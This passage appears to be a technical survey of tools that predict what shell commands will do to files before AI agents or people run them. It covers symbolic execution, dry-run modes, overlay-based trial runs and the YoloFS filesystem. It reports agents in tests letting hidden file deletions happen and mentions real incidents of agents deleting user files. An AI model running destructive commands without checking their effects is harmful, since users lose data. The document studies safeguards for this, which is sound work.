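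With the search, SaSh took less than 30 seconds to find a bug in a version of debootstrap, a Debian script that installs a basic system, which it had not found after an hour without the search. If an argument is empty, the script deletes the working directory, which for one user was the home directory. The assignment that causes the deletion is 276 lines above it, before a loop with 20 branches that reads the options.

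### The Steam updater in five steps

The Steam script sets STEAMROOT from the output of a nested `cd` and `echo`, and deletes everything in that directory hundreds of lines later. SaSh's analysis of the bug has five steps:

1. It gives the unknown value of STEAMROOT the symbol *x* and starts on the nested command.
2. It reaches `cd "${0%/*}"`. The argument could be any string, but it has to lead to a directory if `cd` is to succeed.
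3. Because `&&` follows, the result of `cd` matters, and the analysis forks into a path where it succeeds and a path where it fails.
4. If `cd` succeeds, `echo` prints the working directory, so *x* = PWD. If `cd` fails, there is no output, so *x* = "".
5. At `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, the specification marks the target as deleted. On the path where `cd` succeeded, the target is the contents of some directory, which may be harmless. On the path where `cd` failed, it is `/*`, and no choice of the remaining unknowns makes that safe.

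SaSh then prints a warning that line 359 deletes `/*` because STEAMROOT is empty. On the full 450-line script, this took 4.8 seconds.

The warning gives the line, the target and the immediate cause, which makes it far more useful than a general alert about `rm -rf`. It doesn't show that the failure occurs when somebody runs the script as `update.sh`, without a path, because SaSh replaced `${0%/*}` with an arbitrary string in step 2. Narsipur made the same simplification in Shseer, arguing that a more exact description would burden the solver without helping to find the bug.

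One repair puts the deletion inside `if [ "$STEAMROOT" != "" ]`. The script could then reach the deletion after a failed `cd` only if *x* were both empty and not empty. The solver detects this contradiction, so SaSh drops the warning.

### How SaSh did on known bugs

Lazarek and colleagues collected 61 shell programs with 116 documented bugs from sources such as GitHub, Stack Overflow and Debian's bug tracker. They ran SaSh on the original and repaired versions of each program. For comparison, they ran ShellCheck, a tool used by over 60% of popular shell repositories on GitHub.

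According to its manual, ShellCheck concentrates on typical beginner and intermediate mistakes. Lazarek and colleagues call it a syntactic tool, meaning that it looks for suspicious patterns in the text, though current versions also analyse how data flows through a script. But ShellCheck does not model what commands do to files.

| | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found | 115 of 116 | 42 of 116 |
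| Programs in which it found a bug | 60 of 61 | 19 of 61 |
| Bugs found in reworded programs | 42 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Found bugs that it still flagged after the repair | 0 | 7 |

The scoring favoured ShellCheck because any related warning from it counted, while SaSh had to describe the precise misbehaviour. In one backup program, ShellCheck got credit for general advice about testing exit statuses, although it had not detected that the relevant condition could never change.

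The 2015 version of ShellCheck gave no relevant warning for the Steam script. Its developers later added a check for the script's pattern, and the current version warns about the deletion, but it gives the same warning for the repaired script.

To make the reworded programs, the researchers took the scripts containing the 42 bugs that ShellCheck had found and changed their text without changing their behavior. In the Steam script, they moved a slash from the deletion command to the line that sets STEAMROOT. ShellCheck found none of the reworded bugs, which is unsurprising because the researchers reworded the scripts to show how brittle its patterns are. SaSh found all 42, which is more informative because it suggests that its results depend on what a script does.

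There is more reason to be cautious about the score of 115 out of 116. SaSh looks for eight kinds of misbehaviour, which Lazarek and colleagues derived by reviewing the same collection of bugs, so a high score on that collection was to be expected. Also, 30 of the bugs are in just two scripts. One is a backup script for the database MongoDB, in which the programmer marked comments with `//` instead of `#`. The other is a start-up file that leaves the PATH variable unset. Most of the programs are also short. Half have 11 lines or fewer, and only a handful are as long as the Steam updater.

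Stronger evidence comes from scripts that nobody had selected for known bugs. In the weeks before submitting their paper, the researchers ran SaSh on open-source repositories and found 70 new bugs in 44 projects, including PyTorch, Kubernetes and Next.js. They checked each bug by hand and reported it. Maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing. Several of the bugs could delete the wrong files. In the build scripts of the P4 compiler, for example, missing quotation marks can make a clean-up remove more than it should. Many others are less dramatic, such as error checks that never run.

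### False alarms and running time

Lazarek and colleagues report no false positives, but their test was narrow. They counted a false positive if SaSh still warned about a bug after its repair. The result shows that SaSh can distinguish a broken script from a corrected one, which ShellCheck failed to do in seven cases, but not how many other warnings appeared. SaSh's printed output for the Steam script includes "more warnings" after the important one, without listing them.

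The other two experiments also leave SaSh's false-alarm rate on ordinary scripts unknown. The researchers ran SaSh on 119 correct scripts from a benchmark collection called Koala, which would have been a good test for false alarms, but they report only how long it took. They also don't say how many warnings they examined and rejected to find the 70 new bugs.

SaSh's running times are encouraging for short scripts. It finished analyzing 77 of the 119 Koala scripts within a second and 110 within a minute. It had not finished three others after an hour because their many loops, conditions and file changes overloaded the solver.

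SaSh can also report bugs before it has finished. It reached the limit of 60 seconds on 11 of the 61 buggy programs, but still found the known bugs in all but one of them. The researchers measured how many of the 116 bugs each version of the tool found within different limits:

| Version | Found within 1 second | Most found | Time needed for the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without optimism or other optimisations | 82 | 97 | 60 seconds |
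| Optimistic, without the search for dangerous commands | 98 | 111 | 40 seconds |
| Full SaSh | 97 | 115 | 60 seconds |

Searching for dangerous commands makes SaSh find one fewer bug with a one-second limit, but four more with a one-minute limit. If SaSh runs out of time without giving a warning, it may not have examined the whole script, so the lack of a warning is weak evidence that the script is safe.

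### The bug that depended on intent

The only bug SaSh missed was in another version of debootstrap. The script normally installs a system in a directory the user names. With the `--print-debs` option, it prints a list of the packages it would need and then deletes that directory.

A user who asks for a list doesn't expect to lose a directory, but the deletion itself isn't inconsistent or unusual, since scripts often delete directories that users name. SaSh could treat every user-supplied path as critical, but Lazarek and colleagues decided against making this the default because it would cause too many false alarms.

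A list of predicted effects would have been more useful here than a list of bugs, because it would have shown the user that a command for printing package names was going to delete a directory. The user could then have stopped it. SaSh has no way to show an effect that it doesn't classify as a bug.

### Why finding bugs is not the same as predicting effects

The eight kinds of misbehaviour determine what SaSh reports:

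| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Deleting a critical path | `rm -rf "$HOME"` |
| Dangerous splitting of a word | `rm -rf /usr/$1` |
| Loss of data | `mv a x.txt; mv b x.txt` |
| A command that must fail | `rm a.txt; cat a.txt` |
| Mismatched input or output | `VAR=$(mv a b)`, although `mv` prints nothing |
| Missing command | running `foo` only if a check shows that it isn't installed |
| Misused name | `cd "$UNBOUND"`, where nothing sets the variable |
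| Faulty control flow | a condition that is always true |

Only the first three mainly concern damage to files. The other five concern scripts that don't work, which developers want to know about but may do no harm. A script can also delete a year's work without matching any of the eight.

For example, suppose a script sets OUT to `build` before running the cleanup command from the beginning, `rm -rf "$OUT"/*tmp*`. The command then deletes `invoice.tmpl` along with the temporary files. SaSh represents everything that matches the wildcard as one unknown path inside `build`, which is not a critical directory, so nothing triggers a warning. The four deletions can't be extracted from its internal state either, because the analysis never looks at the names in the directory. Lazarek and colleagues therefore could not have calculated precision and recall for effects from their tests.

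SaSh also fails to detect some effects at all. By default, it follows a loop for only three rounds unless the script lists every item to loop over, so it can miss a variable that reaches a dangerous value in the fourth. It ignores `trap`, which programmers often use to delete temporary files when a script ends. It interprets `eval` only if the whole text to be run is known. It runs background commands one after another, so it can't find damage that depends on two processes running at the same time.

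Some of the simplifications can cause false alarms instead. A `case` statement chooses between branches by comparing a value with patterns. SaSh doesn't add the result of the comparison to the path condition, so it may follow a combination of branches that no real run could take.

These omissions are reasonable in a tool for finding bugs, because almost all of them make the analysis faster or reduce the number of pointless warnings. But they mean that a script can produce no warnings and still have effects, including harmful ones.

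### Using it on an agent's commands

Most of the 61 programs are scripts that people wrote, but six are commands that Claude issued, taken from public reports. These six contain eight of the 116 bugs, and SaSh found all eight. It analysed each command in at most 0.12 seconds, fast enough for a harness to run the check before every command.

If one account of the August 2026 loss, in which an agent tested its own deletion script, is correct, SaSh would probably have helped there too. If a script sets `TARGET` to the home directory and later runs `rm -rf "$TARGET"`, the connection is visible in the text no matter how many lines separate the two, but a rule that checks one line at a time would miss it.

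SaSh could not have predicted the damage from the September 2026 deletion, because it depended on 614 junctions on the disk and SaSh's map cannot represent junctions. SaSh also cannot distinguish the two projects with different Makefiles, because its model leaves out the contents of files. Without a specification for `make`, it treats `make clean` as changing nothing in either project. It does not analyse the Python scripts that agents write and run.

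However, an agent's command is in one respect easier to analyze than a script that a developer is about to publish. The harness will run the command on one machine, whose variables and directories it can inspect, while the developer has to consider every machine the script may run on. Shseer can already start from the real environment, including the current working directory, instead of unknown values. If OUT is known to be empty, the analysis doesn't need to fork, and the cleanup command's target is certain to be at the root. Nobody has published results from using symbolic execution this way on a large set of agents' commands.

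*NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell operated through a language model, proposes using symbolic execution in another way, to choose inputs worth testing. It would symbolically execute the code that connects a script's commands, then run the script on the chosen inputs in temporary sandboxes. The external commands would actually run there, so the system would not depend entirely on correct descriptions of them written in advance.

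## Can a command's own dry-run mode be trusted?

Symbolic execution needs somebody to describe each command in advance, but some programs can report their own effects. For example, `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that `git clean -f` would delete, without deleting them. A program in dry-run mode receives its arguments after the shell has expanded them and looks at the real files, so it uses much more of the system state than a text filter or SaSh does. The report's reliability depends on how the program's developers built the option.

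### Two paths through one program

In PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, commands share a standard dry-run option called `-WhatIf`. Marquette, in *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, gives a function that deletes a file. Its central line is:

`if($PSCmdlet.ShouldProcess($file.Name)){ $file.Delete() }`

In a normal run, `ShouldProcess` returns true and the function deletes the file. With `-WhatIf`, `ShouldProcess` prints a description of the change and returns false, so the function skips the deletion. Marquette puts this check as close to the change as possible so that the dry run still runs the setup and validation code and shows any errors there.

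A dry run is fast because it skips the change, but this also means that the report comes from different code than the effect, and nothing forces the two to agree. With `-WhatIf`, Marquette's function prints `Performing the operation "Test-ShouldProcess" on target "myfile1.txt"`, which names the function and the file but doesn't mention deletion. A developer can supply a clearer description, but can also forget to update it when the function changes. The release notes of rsync, a program for copying files, list a bug that made its dry run print an incorrect message about creating a backup directory with some settings.

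A dry-run option applies only to the program that receives it. In `rsync -an src/ backup/ && rm -r src`, the `-n` stops `rsync` from copying anything. `rsync` then exits with 0, as it would after a successful copy, so `rm` runs and deletes the only copy of the files.

### Git and rsync

The Git manual describes `git clean -n` this way: "Don't actually remove anything, just show what would be done." But the dry run and the real command usually have different options. By default, `git clean` deletes nothing without `-f`, so people typically run the command with `-n`, read the list, and replace `-n` with `-f`. If they write `-f` twice, Git also deletes untracked repositories nested inside the project, which it otherwise skips. Somebody who checks `git clean -nd` and then runs `git clean -ffd` can therefore lose a nested repository, including its history, that the dry run did not list for deletion,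 though `git clean -nffd` would have.

The developers of `rsync` make a stronger promise. With `--itemize-changes`, the program prints a line for each change, and the rsync manual says these lines should be identical in a dry run and the real run that follows. Any difference is a bug, "barring intentional trickery and system call failures". System calls can fail because the disk is full or the user lacks permission, so the dry run may list changes that don't happen. A failure can also stop `rsync` from deleting other files. The `--delete` option removes files from the destination that the source doesn't have, but `rsync` turns these deletions off if the sending side has a read error. A dry run doesn't read the files' contents to send them, so it can miss the error and list deletions that the real run skips.

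The promise doesn't cover the transfer statistics. A dry run sends no file data, so its count of bytes sent is too low, and an approver can't use that count to judge how much data would leave the machine.

The log file from an `rsync` dry run can leave out changes that a real run would make. Laplante (2008), in *rsync fails to log files "sent" with options*, reported that a dry run listed every change on the screen, but the log omitted the files that would be copied. In the six lines he quoted, the screen showed five files and one directory, and the log contained only the directory. Taken as a prediction, that part of the log has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/6. The developer Wayne Davison replied that the log follows the rules for a server's log, which records only transfers that actually happen. Another developer, Matt McCutchen, objected that by this logic the log shouldn't include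 the directory either. Lamprou and colleagues found that the log file still left out effects when they tested `rsync` for their 2026 paper.

### Dry runs that make real changes

According to GNU's manual, `make -n` prints the recipes needed to bring the targets up to date without executing them. A recipe is the list of shell commands a Makefile gives for building a target. `make -n clean` therefore prints the deletion command from each project's Makefile, which is enough to tell apart the two projects in which an agent proposes `make clean && make`.

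Even in dry-run mode (`make -n`), `make` runs every recipe line that begins with `+` or contains `$(MAKE)` or `${MAKE}`, and any recipe needed to update a makefile that the main one includes. Large projects often start a second `make` from a recipe, and the first `make` can show what the second would do only by starting it, also in dry-run mode. But the first `make` runs the whole line, including any other commands on it.

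A user reported to GNU (2022), as a bug, that a dry run of `make` had executed a line of his Makefile. The line started an inner `make` and piped its output to `tee`, which writes it to a log file. The dry run skipped the step that creates the log directory but still ran the line with `tee`. The reply was that `make` could not do any better, and that people have to write their recipes with `-n`, the dry-run flag, in mind. The printed list doesn't show which lines `make` has already executed, so an approver could mistake a real change for a proposed one.

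`make -n` also prints commands, not their effects. If a recipe's shell command is `rm -rf "$OUT"/*tmp*`, the dry run prints it without expanding the shell variable or the wildcard, so the approver still has to work out which files it will delete.

PowerShell's `-WhatIf` can fail in a worse way, by letting a command make real changes during a dry run. Running a function with `-WhatIf` sets a variable, `$WhatIfPreference`, which the commands it calls normally inherit. According to Marquette, the variable is not inherited when a function in one script module calls a function in another. If a user runs a clean-up function with `-WhatIf`, and that function calls a second module to delete old files, the second module deletes them for real and prints no "What if" line. Each module can pass its own tests, because the fault appears only when one calls the other. Marquette advises developers to pass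 `-WhatIf` explicitly in every call and never to rely on inheritance between script modules, which make up most of the modules people write or download.

A harness that approved every command with a dry-run option automatically would therefore let some real changes through.

### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Ansible configures servers by working through a list of tasks. In check mode, it reports whether each task would change anything. According to *ansible operations*, the University of Tartu's guide for its administrators, adding `--diff` also shows which lines of a configuration file would change, but check mode skips tasks that run a shell command because Ansible can't predict their result.

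Ansible's documentation describes a workaround in which the user names a file that the command creates. Ansible then predicts that the command will run unless the file already exists. This doesn't predict what else the command changes, and *command.py*, Ansible's source file for such tasks, lists no support for showing differences. Shell commands can therefore change any number of files without the report showing it.

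Skipping a task also affects the tasks after it. In *variables in "--check" mode* (2014), a discussion on Ansible's mailing list, a user described tasks that store their result in a variable that later tasks test. In check mode, nothing sets the variable, so the later test fails with an error. James Cammarata recommended first testing whether the variable exists. Ansible then skips the later task instead of stopping, so the dry run finishes but omits a task that the real run may carry out.

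The same problem arises with `make clean && make`. In a project that is already built, `make -n clean && make -n` reports that the second step has nothing to do, because the first step hasn't deleted anything. The real command recompiles the whole project. Each dry run in a sequence starts from the present state, not the state the previous command would have left.

### Plans that the real run carries out

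Terraform creates and changes servers and other infrastructure to match a written configuration. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform makes a plan by reading the current state of the infrastructure, comparing it with the configuration, and proposing actions that would remove the differences. If the user saves the plan to a file and gives that file to `terraform apply`, Terraform performs only the changes listed in it, according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*.

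Terraform's saved plan is a better design than a separate reporting path, because the real run carries out the plan that the user approved instead of working out the changes again. Without a saved plan, `terraform apply` makes a new one and asks for approval of that.

Some details are missing even from a saved plan. In HashiCorp's sample output, the plan for a randomly generated name gives its length but marks its identifier "(known after apply)". An approver can see that Terraform will create the object, but not every value it will have.

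The infrastructure may also change after Terraform makes the plan, which is another check-to-use gap. HashiCorp warns that such changes can alter the final effect and tells users to recheck the plan before applying it. It says its hosted service automatically discards saved plans once they are stale. Users can speed up planning with `-refresh=false`, but Terraform then ignores changes made outside it, so the plan may be incomplete or wrong. Saving a plan also has a side effect, since the file can contain passwords and other sensitive values in readable form.

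Kubernetes, a system for running programs in containers across many machines, has two dry-run modes. With `--dry-run=client`, its command-line tool prints the object it would send to the server but doesn't send it. The output leaves out any default values the server would add and any changes or refusals by the server's policy checks. With `--dry-run=server`, the tool sends the request, and the server adds the defaults and runs the policy checks without storing the result. Other parts of Kubernetes act only on stored objects, so if the request is to keep five copies of a program running, neither mode lists the containers that Kubernetes would start or stop.

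### Five dry runs compared with real runs

Lamprou and colleagues appear to be the only researchers to have compared dry runs with captured executions. They ran each of five commands twice, once in its dry-run mode and once for real under `try`, which captured the file changes and then discarded them.

| Command | What it does | Agreement between the two reports | Running time under try, relative to the dry run |
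|---|---|---|---|
| `git clean` | deletes untracked files | same effects | 69.8 times |
| `patch` | applies a file of edits | same effects | 82.6 times |
| `rename` | renames files | same effects, written differently | 4.9 times |
| `rsync` | copies files | dry run's log file leaves out effects | 7.8 times |
| `stow` | manages links to installed software | same effects | 6.3 times |

For `rename`, the dry run printed `a -> b`, while `try` reported that `a` was deleted and `b` created. These reports are equivalent, but a program that compared them literally would count two misses and one false alarm. Anyone who measures the precision and recall of dry runs has to convert the reports to a common form first.

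The dry runs took 0.03 seconds on average and the real runs 0.26 seconds, a difference that hardly matters to an agent that waits for a language model between commands. The difference would be larger for long jobs. A real run of `rsync`, for example, has to copy all the data, even if `try` discards the copy afterwards.

The results are encouraging for these five commands, but each does a single, well-defined job. The test did not include `make`, PowerShell or Ansible, where the documented failures are more serious. Each real run also started from the same state as the dry run, so the test did not cover changes that happen between the two.

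### Commands without a dry run

Many destructive commands have no dry-run mode. Lamprou and colleagues give `find . -name '*tmp*' -delete` as an example, and GNU's `rm`, `mv` and `cp` have none either. A script that an agent writes has one only if the agent adds it.

People often improvise a substitute. Putting `echo` in front of the cleanup command makes the shell expand the wildcard and print the result:

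`rm -rf build/a.tmp build/b.tmp build/invoice.tmpl build/tmp.log`

This would have shown that the command was about to delete `invoice.tmpl`. But the shell still runs any nested command while it expands the line, and the output doesn't list the contents of any directory it names.

The usual substitute for a dry run of `find` is to replace `-delete` with `-print`, which lists the matching files and directories. This can raise false alarms. If the directory `tmp_build` matches the pattern but contains a file, `main.o`, that doesn't, `-print` lists the directory even though `-delete` can't remove it, because it isn't empty.

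A harness can't add the same dry-run option to every command, because programs use different names for it, including `--dry-run`, `--simulate`, `--just-print` and `-n`, and `-n` can mean something else. `mv -n` moves the file unless the destination already exists. Even within Git, `git clean -n` deletes nothing, while `git commit -n` makes a real commit and skips some of the project's checks.

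## What does a trial run in a sandbox show?

A trial run executes the command but keeps its file changes apart from the live files, so it can list the effects even of a command that has no dry-run mode, such as `find . -name '*tmp*' -delete`. With Lamprou and colleagues' tool, the user only has to type `try` in front of the command.

### Capturing changes in a separate layer

try relies on OverlayFS, a part of the Linux kernel that combines two directory trees into one. Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, calls them "lower" and "upper". In a trial run, the lower layer is the live filesystem, and the upper layer starts empty. The command sees only the combination. When it uses a filename, the kernel looks in the upper layer first and then in the lower one.

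- If the command reads a live file, the kernel takes the contents from the lower layer and records nothing in the upper one.
- If the command opens a live file for writing, the kernel first copies the whole file to the upper layer. All writes go to the copy.
- If the command deletes a live file, the kernel puts a marker with the same name, called a whiteout, in the upper layer. The whiteout hides the file from the command, but the file stays where it was.

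Suppose a directory contains `header.txt`, `report.txt` and `draft.txt`, and an agent runs this command:

`cat header.txt >> report.txt && rm draft.txt`

The shell opens `report.txt` for appending, so the kernel copies it to the upper layer. `cat` reads `header.txt` and adds its text to the copy. `rm` then deletes `draft.txt`, and the kernel creates a whiteout.

| File | Lower layer (live) | Upper layer | What the command now sees |
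|---|---|---|---|
| `header.txt` | unchanged | nothing | the original file |
| `report.txt` | unchanged | a full copy with the added text | the longer version |
| `draft.txt` | unchanged | a whiteout | no such file |

try compares the upper layer with the live files and lists `report.txt` as modified and `draft.txt` as deleted. The list would look the same if `header.txt` contained passwords, because reading a file leaves nothing in the upper layer.

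With OUT set to `build`, the cleanup command `rm -rf "$OUT"/*tmp*` would leave four whiteouts, including one for `invoice.tmpl`. If nothing changes before the real deletion, the list of whiteouts has a precision and recall of 1. A trial run of `make clean && make` also works where separate dry runs fail, because the second `make` starts with the files the first one left and recompiles the project.

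The upper layer contains only the final state of the files, so it doesn't show a temporary file that the command created and then deleted. The layer can also contain files that the command never changed. Brown notes that the kernel copies a file as soon as a program opens it for reading and writing, even if the program then only reads it. A tool that counted every copied file as a change would raise false alarms.

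### Giving one command a private view

The overlay has to appear in place of the live filesystem for the command being tested, but not for any other program. Linux does this with namespaces, which give a group of processes its own version of a system resource. try uses four kinds:

| Namespace | What it gives the command |
|---|---|
| Mount | its own arrangement of filesystems, with the overlay in place of the live files |
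| User | the appearance of being the administrator, which try needs to mount the overlay |
| Process | its own list of processes, so that it can't stop programs outside the trial |
| Network | its own network connections, or none |

Anything the command starts runs inside the same namespaces, so try also captures the changes made by a script's subprocesses.

To see which files a command reads, the user can turn on system-call tracing in `try`. The standard Linux tool `strace` then records, in order, each file the command opens and its other operations on paths. It normally skips the individual reads and writes that follow, because tracing them would slow the command down. It does record failed attempts to open a file, because a command may behave differently if a file is missing.

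After the command finishes, the user can apply all of its changes, some of them or none. To commit a change, try moves the captured file over the live one, or deletes the live file if there is a whiteout. The user can also save the changes and run another command on top of them, so an agent could finish a task that takes several commands before anyone commits anything.

Committing the captured files is safer than discarding them and running the command again, because an installer, for example, might download a newer version the second time. Terraform's saved plans have a similar advantage, but they list planned actions, while `try` saves the finished result.

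Researchers built related systems long before AI agents used shells. Solitude (2008) ran untrusted applications on a private, copy-on-write view of the filesystem. TxOS (2009) let a program make a series of system calls that took effect together or not at all. MBOX (2013) intercepted system calls to tell users about unwanted changes. On an ordinary Linux system, `try` mainly adds partial commits and lets users stack one command's uncommitted changes on another's.

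### How accurately try captures effects

Lamprou and colleagues tested try on 25 benchmarks, five for each of the uses they had in mind.

| Use | What they ran | Running time with try |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a language model's suggestions | five ChatGPT scripts that update, compress, find, search and sort files | 1.1 to 1.9 times a normal run |
| Finding which commands depend on each other | five data-processing and build scripts | 1.0 to 1.7 times |
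| Containing risky third-party code | five projects with harmful Git hooks | 1.0 to 1.3 times |
| Replacing dry runs | `git clean`, `patch`, `rename`, `rsync`, `stow` | 4.9 to 82.6 times the dry run |
| Learning command specifications | `cp`, `ls`, `rm`, `sed`, `xargs` | 1.7 to 8.3 times a normal run |

In all 25 cases, the commands produced the same output as without `try` and, once their changes were committed, the same files. The researchers confirmed this by inspection and by comparing checksums of the entire filesystem tree.

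These tests give much better evidence about file effects than the tests of text filters or SaSh, which compared verdicts or bug reports with labels. But they cover only a small set of easy commands. The five ChatGPT scripts, for example, do routine jobs and contain no mistakes that try could reveal. The benchmarks measure whether try captures a command's effects, but they don't test whether a user reading the list of changes would notice a harmful deletion.

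The large ratios in the table come mostly from very short commands, because setting up and removing the private view takes a roughly fixed time. Running `echo`, which changes no files, took 165 milliseconds. Commands that produce many files take longer. Creating 10,000 small files took 11 seconds, including 6.3 seconds for try to leave the namespace.

try was also faster than Docker, a widely used container system, in every benchmark. The difference ranged from 1.1 to 225.7 times, because the Docker version had to copy the input files into a container and the results out again. In try, the command reads the live files directly.

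### Learning specifications from trial runs

A trial run shows what one command does in one system state. Tracing many runs of the same program can produce a more general description of its behavior, which tools such as SaSh and Shseer need.

Lamprou and colleagues traced a `grep` search of two files, and the record lists `one.txt` before `two.txt`, and the output after both. A tool that splits the search to speed it up must preserve that order. The researchers collected such facts from 1,562 traced runs of five utilities. The resulting partial specifications matched or extended those that experts had written by hand for PaSh, a tool that parallelizes shell scripts.

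*Caruca* also derives what a command needs and what it changes. It uses a language model to extract a command's options from its manual, as Lazarek, Jung and colleagues proposed, and runs each generated command in an overlay. The trace of `rm path` contains a read and a deletion if the path leads to a file, but if it leads to a directory, `rm` fails and changes nothing. Caruca combines such observations into a specification in which `rm path` requires a file, while `rm -r -f path` also accepts a directory or a path that doesn't exist.

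The number of combinations grows quickly, so Caruca tries at most four options at a time by default. This limit is based on 665,000 commands in shell scripts from GitHub, only nine of which used five or more options. Even so, `rm` alone requires 8,749,056 combinations of options, arguments and file states. Caruca produced partial specifications for 103 of 120 commands within an hour, and for all but one within a day.

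Its specifications were correct for 59 of 60 commands that already had handwritten ones. Most of the handwritten ones came from tools for speeding up scripts and described matters such as whether a command can run in parallel. Only 12 came from Shseer, which needs a full account of file effects, so the result is limited evidence that this approach could solve SaSh's shortage of specifications.

Caruca's tests also leave out situations that caused real accidents. The test files include no symbolic links, so Caruca cannot detect that `cp -R` may copy a link instead of the files it points to. The tests don't vary environment variables either, which can change how some programs behave.

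### Running commands early and checking for conflicts

*hS* (Liargkovas, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses trial runs to make scripts faster. It starts later commands before earlier ones have finished, a technique called speculative execution that processors have long used for machine instructions. hS runs each speculative command in an overlay and traces which paths it reads and writes. It keeps the result only if no earlier command in the script has written to something the speculative command read.

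Take three commands in a row, all started at the same time:

| Command | Reads | Writes | What hS does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sort names.txt > sorted.txt` | `names.txt` | `sorted.txt` | runs it normally |
| `wc -l notes.txt > count.txt` | `notes.txt` | `count.txt` | keeps the early result |
| `head sorted.txt > top.txt` | `sorted.txt` | `top.txt` | discards the early result and runs it again |

The early run of `head` looked for `sorted.txt` before `sort` had finished writing it, so the result of `head` may be wrong. hS counts a failed lookup as a read, so it detects the conflict even if `sorted.txt` did not exist yet. It also commits results in the script's original order.

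The dependencies in this example are visible in the text, but hS finds them by tracing the commands, so it can also find dependencies that the text doesn't show. In one genetics script, it discovers that a command looks for an index file created by an earlier command, even though the earlier command's arguments don't name the file.

An overlay can hold back file changes but not messages to other computers or signals to other programs. hS blocks these during an early run, marks the command as unsafe and runs it once, normally, when its turn comes. The trial therefore shows that the command tried to use the network, but not what it would have done with the connection. When hS runs the unsafe command normally, it also discards the early results of all later commands, because it does not trace what an unsafe command writes.

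On 49 scripts, hS was on average 2.6 times as fast as Bash, and at best 9.3 times as fast. It slowed down seven scripts, most of which took less than ten seconds anyway. The output and exit status matched Bash's in every comparison, which matters more for prediction than the speed does. If hS had overlooked an important dependency, a command would have worked with outdated files, and the output would probably have differed.

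Discarded early runs accounted for 17% of the execution time on average. Capturing also added about 217 milliseconds per command, and hS was 6.2 to 7.2 times slower than Bash on a test that created thousands of small files.

The conflict check would also be useful to an approver. Suppose an agent finishes a trial run at noon and the user approves the changes at 12:30. In between, a colleague may have edited a file that the command read, so the captured result no longer matches what the command would do. Even so, `try` moves the captured files into place, and if the colleague edited a file that the command also changed, that edit is lost. Comparing the command's reads and writes with everything that has changed since noon would detect both problems. Liargkovas and colleagues use the check only to reorder the commands of one script, but the check-to-use gap creates the same problem when a person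 has to approve the changes.

### YoloFS, a filesystem for agents

Zhong and colleagues argue that OverlayFS is a poor fit for agents, which run hundreds of commands in a session. A single upper layer mixes all their effects, so the user can't undo the last command and keep the rest. Adding a new layer after every command solves this but slows each file lookup, and in the researchers' test OverlayFS failed at about 50 layers. Renaming a large live file is also slow, because OverlayFS has to copy its contents.

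The YoloFS filesystem stores changed file contents separately from the directory tree. It keeps a map from each path to its current contents, and a journal of every change to that map. A rename changes only the map. By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal, then shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. The agent can't commit its own changes, so at the end the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them.

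Snapshots cannot undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also controls access to files. A rule for each path can allow all access, allow only reading, refuse access, ask the user before any access, or ask only before writing. When a command needs the user's approval, YoloFS pauses it and shows the path and the operation, such as reading `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, a private login key. The user can answer for that access only or save the answer as a rule. Judging one such access is much easier than deciding whether to approve `cargo build`, which compiles a project and may run code from any library the project uses.

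### Tests with hidden side effects

The agent corrected 8 of the 11 tasks with hidden damage. These tasks used projects of only 10 to 41 lines. Each task was routine, such as checking the code's style, but the command for it also destroyed files. The researchers varied how hard it was to find the damage by reading the project beforehand.

| Where the damage was hidden | Tasks | Agent undid it | Damage the agent accepted |
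|---|---|---|---|
| In one readable script | 3 | 2 | a deployment script deleted the source directory |
| In a script started by a Makefile | 3 | 2 | an installer replaced the user's settings |
| Behind at least three levels of scripts | 2 | 2 | none |
| In a compiled program without source code | 3 | 2 | a repair tool reset the settings |

The agent did about as well with compiled programs as with readable scripts, which makes sense because it judged the changed files and did not need to understand the program. When a style checker deleted two files, the agent found this "unusual for a linting tool" and restored them. But it accepted the damage when there was a plausible reason for it. A deployment might well move source files, for example, and an installer might write new settings.

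Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program, identified its effects and asked the user. Copilot also let the damage happen in 10 tasks. Gemini let it happen in 9 and couldn't run the command in the other 2. Codex asked for permission in all 11 but showed only the command, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

All of these tasks contained damage, so they don't show how often an agent with YoloFS would undo legitimate changes. The sample was also small, with eleven tiny projects, and the agent with YoloFS used only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may judge the changes better or inspect more scripts before running them.

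The second experiment is somewhat reassuring about false alarms. It consisted of 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file inside the project, outside it or through a symbolic link.

| | Tasks completed | Questions to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
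| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS didn't ask the user about files inside the project, since the user could still reject those changes later. It roughly halved Claude Code's questions, and no fewer tasks succeeded. But a program answered every question by allowing the access, so the experiment measured how often each harness interrupts its user. It didn't test whether people would answer questions about paths better than questions about commands.

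YoloFS read and wrote a large file about as fast as Ext4, the ordinary Linux filesystem it ran on. In a longer test, the researchers built the Linux kernel repeatedly while applying a series of changes. YoloFS took about as long as Ext4 until the end, when it needed another 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS.

### Where a trial differs from a normal run

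Some commands behave differently in the private view than on the real machine. By default, `try` lets commands use the network, so a `git push` in a trial run updates the real remote repository, and discarding the local changes does not reverse the push. The `-x` option cuts off the network, but then the push fails and the list doesn't show what the push would have done.

A command in a trial also appears to run as the administrator, and some programs, such as npm, may behave differently for that user. The command can also write to files the user has marked read-only. If `thesis.txt` is read-only, `echo test > thesis.txt` normally fails, but in a trial it may succeed, and try would then list a change that a normal run could not make. A trial can also fail where a normal run would succeed. Lamprou and colleagues explain that a command in a trial can't switch to another user or work on files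 that other users own, so a system installer may stop halfway.

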